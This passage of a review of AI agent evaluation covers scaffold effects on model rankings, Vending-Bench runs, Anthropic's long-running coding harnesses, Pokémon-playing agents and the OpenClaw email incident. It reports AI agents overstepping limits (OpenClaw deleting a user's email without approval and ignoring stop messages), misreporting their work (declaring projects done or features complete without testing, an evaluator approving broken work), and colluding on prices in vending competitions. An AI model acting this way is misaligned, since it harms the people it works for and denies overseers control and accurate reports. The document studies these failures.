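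Hardy and colleagues also estimated how closely rankings of the same models on the same tasks would agree between two scaffolds. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the estimates ranged from 0.15 for Online-Mind2Web to 0.85 for CORE-Bench Hard, in which agents reproduce the results of scientific papers. The Online-Mind2Web estimate is uncertain, with plausible values from almost 0 to 0.58, because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds. These usually included a general-purpose scaffold and one made for the benchmark, so they may differ more than the scaffolds most developers would choose between. Agreement also falls when the models are similar, even on a good benchmark.

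These "model" rankings come from agent runs, so they don't show how well a bare-model test would predict agent rankings. But they suggest that the test's usefulness would depend heavily on the task. If two scaffolds agree as little as they seem to on Online-Mind2Web, even a perfect measure of general ability would poorly predict the ranking under either one, though it could predict rankings well on CORE-Bench Hard. The correlations between the WMIP probe and the function-calling leaderboard came from a single set of published scores, so they might be quite different with another scaffold.

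Spreading the same total number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one raised the projected reliability of model rankings from about 0.44 to 0.75.

### Predicting an agent from its parts

Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, are more optimistic about treating the model and scaffold separately. They used a method from educational testing that gives each student an ability and each question a difficulty. Here the agent's ability is the model's ability plus the scaffold's, with no interaction:

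chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(model + scaffold − difficulty))

Suppose two models have abilities of 1 and 2, two scaffolds have abilities of 0.5 and 1.5, and a task has a difficulty of 1.5. In the weaker scaffold, the models succeed 50% and 73% of the time. In the stronger one, they succeed 73% and 88% of the time. The better model still leads, but its lead shrinks from 23 points to 15 because it has less room to improve. A decomposition of the percentages would count this change as interaction between model and scaffold. Some of the interaction in crossed studies may therefore come from models getting close to 100% rather than from scaffolds suiting some models better than others.

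Ge and colleagues estimated these abilities from public results on two coding benchmarks, leaving out some agents. They then predicted the results of agents whose model and scaffold had each appeared in the data, but never together. They measured accuracy as the probability that a successful attempt had received a higher predicted chance of success than a failed one, so guessing would score 0.5.

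| Prediction based on | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Average success on the task, ignoring the agent | 0.852 | 0.839 |
| Model and scaffold estimated separately | 0.930 | 0.923 |
| All the data, including the agent's own results | 0.949 | 0.935 |

Adding the model's ability to the scaffold's achieved at least 80% of the possible improvement over ignoring the agent. Ge and colleagues also tried letting some models be more sensitive to scaffold quality than others, but this did no better. They warn that simple addition may become less accurate as developers train models with particular scaffolds.

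This is good evidence that a model's ability carries over from one coding scaffold to another, but weaker evidence that the ranking of similar models does. Task difficulty alone provides most of the predictive accuracy, so an interaction between model and scaffold large enough to reverse the ranking of two similar models might barely lower it. The estimates of model ability also come from agents on the same benchmark, and a short test of the model without a scaffold might give much less accurate estimates.

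The separate estimates for the model and scaffold can also reduce the number of tasks needed to test the complete agent. For 30 new combinations on SWE-bench Verified, an estimate from these two parts was as accurate as testing the agent on about ten random tasks. After about 40 tasks, adding that estimate to the agent's own results no longer helped.

### Testing how the agent uses its memory

Crossed studies can measure an interaction between model and scaffold without explaining what causes it. In *Agentic Cognitive Depth*, Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026) propose tests of the agent's whole run that could help explain it. The tests would score an agent separately on how it uses its control loop, memory, tools and planning, and on how well it monitors its own progress. The paper distinguishes having a memory store from using it well, because an agent with an adequate store can still fail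 to reconcile new information with what is already there.

To test this, an evaluator could plant facts that later information contradicts, vary how long the agent has to wait before using a fact, and extend the session beyond the context window. In the online shop example, the agent might first record that the payment company needs dollars and learn ten files later that it now accepts cents. A good agent would update its note and convert the payment file to cents. An agent that saved both facts but acted on the old one would score badly even though its memory store worked.

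Such a test would keep the scaffold in place while measuring something that depends on the model, as the personal view of an aid suggests. Upreti and colleagues have not yet run the tests, but they expect that agents with the same overall success rate can have different profiles, and that these profiles will predict different failures in use.

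## What long runs show when memory tools are already in place

Researchers and developers have published records of agents that worked for hours, days or weeks with access to notes and summaries. Unlike a success rate, these records can show what information an agent had when it went wrong. They rarely show how much the memory tools contributed, because most of these agents ran only a few times and seldom ran without the tools for comparison.

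### A vending machine business

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave language models a simulated vending machine to run. The agent starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee. It finds suppliers with a search engine, orders goods by email, and instructs a second agent that stocks the machine, sets prices and collects the cash. Each action moves the clock forward five minutes to five hours. A run lasts up to 2,000 messages and usually takes about 25 million tokens, but it ends early if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row.

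Each of these jobs is easy, so the main difficulty is doing them sensibly for months of simulated time. The model receives only the last 30,000 tokens of its history. To compensate, it has a scratchpad, a store of named values, and a database it can search by meaning, none with a set size limit.

Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times and had one person do the task once. The table shows the results for some of the models. Net worth includes cash and unsold stock.

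| | Average net worth | Lowest net worth | Average units sold | Fewest units sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 1,560 | 0 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 831 | 0 |
| Person (one run) | $844 | $844 | 344 | 344 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 375 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 258 | 108 |

Sonnet made by far the most money on average, but it increased its net worth in only three of its five runs, compared with four of five for o3-mini. Five runs each are too few for that difference to mean much, but they show that even the best model could not run the business reliably.

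The breakdowns usually began on the expected delivery date given in a supplier's email. The agent assumed that morning that the goods had arrived, although they might come later in the day. When it told the second agent to stock the machine, it got an error. A person could have waited for the email announcing the delivery or checked the inventory again later. In one run, Sonnet instead declared the business closed, and when the simulation kept charging the daily fee, it reported the charges to the FBI as a crime. After a similar mistake, o3-mini began typing descriptions of its actions instead of calling the tools, and continued for about 1,300 messages until the run ended.

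A better memory store would probably not have prevented these failures. The agent had the supplier's email and could have checked the inventory at any time. If it had made a note, it would probably have recorded the goods as delivered. It lacked the judgment to treat the error as a sign that its assumption was wrong. More than 800 messages after declaring that the business had failed, Gemini 2.0 Flash recovered from one such breakdown when it noticed that the delivery email was dated later than its attempt to restock.

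Backlund and Petersson also argue from the timing that memory limits did not cause the breakdowns. Across nine models, the average day on which sales stopped had a correlation of only 0.17 with the average day on which the 30,000 tokens of history filled up. This argument is weaker than the records of individual runs. It does count against the idea that agents failed only because their input kept growing, since the input stopped growing once the history was full. But each new message then displaced an old one, so forgetting could have caused a breakdown weeks later, and seven of the nine models did stop selling after their history had filled up.

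The low correlation also depends on one model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, which stopped selling 86 days before its history filled up. Without it, the correlation rises to 0.81. Even that would not show that memory caused the agents to stop selling, because an agent that gets through more days per message will tend to reach both a full history and its last sale later.

The agents also made poor use of their memory stores. Sonnet wrote a long summary on its scratchpad every day but never read one back. Writing the summaries may still have helped, as writing out steps does. In a separate test, GPT-4o mini did worse when it could see more of its history, and it did not use its memory tools significantly more when it could see less. Backlund and Petersson did not test any agent without the stores, so we can't tell how much they helped.

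### Later versions of the test

Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a harder version that lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. According to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, the agent has tools for notes and reminders, and the scaffold trims its context to 69,000 tokens. Andon Labs, which made both versions, estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 in the year, far more than the models have earned.

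Newer models have also run simulated vending machines in competition with each other. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its competitors and soon sold below it. Distill Intelligence, a news aggregator, reports that the newer Claude Fable 5 underperformed on Vending-Bench and formed price-fixing cartels in most runs.

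An agent's balance is therefore a poor measure of its memory or coherence. An agent might keep perfect track of its orders and still earn little because it negotiates badly or a competitor undercuts it. Finding the cause requires reading the record of the run, as Backlund and Petersson did.

### Anthropic's scaffolds for long coding work

Anthropic's *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents* (2025) describes a scaffold for coding work that spans many context windows, and summarizes the failures Anthropic had seen. Some agents tried to build everything at once, ran out of context and left the code half finished. Others found existing work at the start of a new session and declared the whole project complete, or marked features as done without testing them properly. To address these failures, Anthropic had one agent write a task list and another build one feature at a time, leaving files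 for the next session.

*Harness design for long-running application development* (Rajasekaran, 2026) describes Anthropic's next harness. A planner expanded a request of one to four sentences into a full specification. A generator then wrote the program one feature at a time, in stages called sprints. An evaluator used the running program as a customer would and sent the generator a list of faults. Before each sprint, the generator and evaluator agreed on the criteria for finishing it, and one sprint had 27.

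The table shows which failure each part targeted and what Rajasekaran did with it when a newer model became available.

| Part | Failure it targeted | With a newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh context with a handoff file | Losing the thread, or finishing early near the context limit | Dropped with Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Sprints | Losing the thread during a long build | Dropped with Claude Opus 4.6 |
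| Planner | Building too few features | Kept |
| Separate evaluator | Approving poor or broken work | Kept, but moved to the end of the build |

Rajasekaran compared the full scaffold with a single agent by having Opus 4.5 build a program for making video games with each. *How Anthropic Builds AI Agents That Don't Fall Apart* reports that the single agent took 20 minutes and cost $9, while the scaffold took six hours and cost $200. In the single agent's program, the characters didn't respond to the controls. The scaffold's version was playable, although a wall blocked the way in one level. The comparison used only one request, and the person who judged the results had also designed the scaffold. The scaffold also used far more time and money, so some of the benefit may have come from the extra work rather than from how the scaffold divided it.

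The evaluator needed a lot of adjustment before it was useful. In early runs it found real faults but dismissed them as minor and approved the work. Rajasekaran read its logs and revised its instructions several times. Even then, it missed some bugs in features it had not tested thoroughly. Separating the evaluator from the generator made the problem easier to correct, but the scaffold still depended on the model's judgment.

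### What newer models made unnecessary

The fresh contexts are the best evidence that a scaffold can compensate for a weakness until training removes it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work as it approached what it took to be its context limit, which Anthropic calls context anxiety. Summarizing the history didn't stop this, so the scaffold cleared the context and started a new agent with a handoff file. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that when the same scaffold ran with Opus 4.5, the habit was gone and the fresh contexts had become "dead weight".

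Since only the model changed, the change in behavior must have come from the model. The scaffold's effect also depended on the model, because fresh contexts helped Sonnet 4.5 but not Opus 4.5. A test for context anxiety in the bare model, if someone built one, might predict which of the two would stop early in a scaffold that only summarizes. It should predict much less in a scaffold that provides fresh contexts, because the scaffold would deal with the weakness in either case.

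But a limit on memory may be harder to train away than a tendency to stop early. Opus 4.5 still had a finite context window, and the scaffold still summarized its history automatically. Training can't restore information that a summary has left out. The newer system in *Scaling Managed Agents* guards against such losses by keeping a full log of the session outside the context window, and the agent can fetch parts of it if it checks the log at the right time.

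The evidence about sprints is harder to interpret. Opus 4.6 worked for more than two hours without sprints while building a music program, which took about four hours and $124 in total. But Rajasekaran had changed the model, the scaffold and the task since the video game test, and had moved the evaluator to the end of the build. After an earlier attempt to simplify the scaffold drastically failed, he removed parts one at a time. That is a better method, but he still judged a few complex programs largely by inspection.

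The planner and evaluator have so far remained useful despite these improvements. Without the planner, the generator started building too soon and produced fewer features. The evaluator found that the music program's recording button changed state when pressed but recorded nothing. Rajasekaran thinks the evaluator is worth its cost when a task is beyond what the model can reliably do alone. By this account, a better model needs less help with the old tasks but may need help again when people give it harder ones. He expects useful scaffolds to change with the models rather than disappear.

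This seems plausible, and it would mean that training removes particular weaknesses without making scaffolds unnecessary in general. But Anthropic sells models and a service for running agents, so it has an interest in showing both that each new model needs less help and that developers will still need good scaffolds.

### False notes in Pokémon

Pokémon Red is a 1990s video game in which the player explores towns, caves and mazes. Developers have had language models play it for weeks at a time, with scaffolds that summarize the history and sometimes store notes. An anonymous developer's 2025 *Research Notes* describes running Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 in nearly the same scaffold, which differed mainly in how it presented text and screenshots to each model.

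The scaffold let the model attach permanent labels to places on the map. This helped a little, for example by helping the model recognize a building it had already seen. But the model occasionally labeled a random piece of ground as an entrance, and the false label could distract it for up to hundreds of actions. The scaffold stored the label and showed it in the right place. The mistake arose because the model misread the screen, and it lasted because the model relied on the label over what the screen showed.

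A better memory could make this worse. In one run, o3 misjudged the position of some items by two squares and spent hundreds of actions looking for them in the wrong place. The developer thinks o3 held on to its mistakes because it was better than the other models at keeping track of its context. Claude 3.7 was noticeably more likely to recognize that one of its own earlier statements was nonsense. o3's problem is related to self-conditioning, but the model keeps acting on one false belief instead of making new errors. A test of recall would probably have favored o3 and would not have revealed the problem.

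The models could also be too skeptical. The scaffold told them which town they were in, read directly from the game's memory, but they often argued that it was wrong. The developer had to instruct them firmly to trust it. The models sometimes believed their own false notes and rejected accurate information from the scaffold, which suggests that an agent's success depends partly on how well the model judges its sources.

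Some useful notes never got written. The developer points out that models have little sense of time, so after solving a puzzle that took a long time, they may not realize the solution is worth recording. A larger or more reliable memory store wouldn't help with this.

*Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's report on its models, describes another Pokémon scaffold, which summarized the history every 100 turns and kept a list of goals. According to a passage of the report quoted in *DeepMind Shows Us the Messy Reality of Agent Building* (2025), the model became "fixated on achieving impossible or irrelevant goals" when a false belief got into this list. Google calls this context poisoning. It could also lead the model to adopt odd strategies, such as deliberately letting all its Pokémon be defeated to return to the nearest Pokémon Center instead of walking out of the area. A false goal can do more damage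 than a false label because it affects decisions throughout the game.

A second model can check the notes, but it may repeat the same mistakes. In *Research Notes*, a separate model call gave the player advice whenever the scaffold summarized the history. This helped on balance, but the adviser sometimes repeated a false belief from the conversation. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes a process called dreaming, which reviews past sessions on a schedule and reorganizes the agent's memory. Because it covers several sessions at once, it might detect that every visit to a supposed entrance had failed. But it would have to infer that the label was wrong, rather than that the agent should try harder.

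The public Pokémon runs are a poor guide to which model is better. *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* notes that Gemini and Claude played under different conditions, and that the developer of Gemini's scaffold was still changing it during the run. The developer's page, *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025), defends giving Gemini a map that filled in as it explored, arguing that people form mental maps while playing and models could not yet do so. Claude finally finished Pokémon Red in May 2026, but by then its scaffold had new tools for zooming in on the screen and saving screenshots, so the improvement may not have come from the model alone.

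### An instruction lost in a summary

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's Superintelligence Labs, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete, and told it not to act until she approved. According to her account, quoted by Willison (2026), this had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that the scaffold had to summarize the history, and the summary left out her instruction. OpenClaw then began deleting her email.

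Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* notes that Yue had given the instruction only in the chat. OpenClaw has a file, MEMORY.md, whose contents survive summarization, but the agent added her instruction to it only after the deletions. On this account, the failure began in the memory store, since the model couldn't follow an instruction it no longer had. The instruction limited what the agent could change, and summaries often lost instructions of that kind in Salle and colleagues' coding sessions.

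The small inbox was a misleading test because it never triggered a summary. It showed that the agent could follow the instruction while it was still in context, but not whether the agent would retain it through a longer task. Repeating the short test many times would not have revealed the problem.

The lost instruction doesn't explain why the agent kept running commands after Yue told it to stop. Her screenshot shows her telling it to stop in three messages over about two minutes. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer. Those messages were new, so the earlier summary could not have removed them. The model may have seen them and carried on, or the scaffold may not have delivered them while the agent was running commands. The screenshot doesn't show which happened. The explanation that the summary lost her original instruction also rests on Yue's account, not on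 a published copy of the summary.

Saving the rule in MEMORY.md would have made the model more likely to see it, but the model could still have disobeyed it. A scaffold that required Yue's approval before running any command to delete email would not have depended on the model's memory or judgment.
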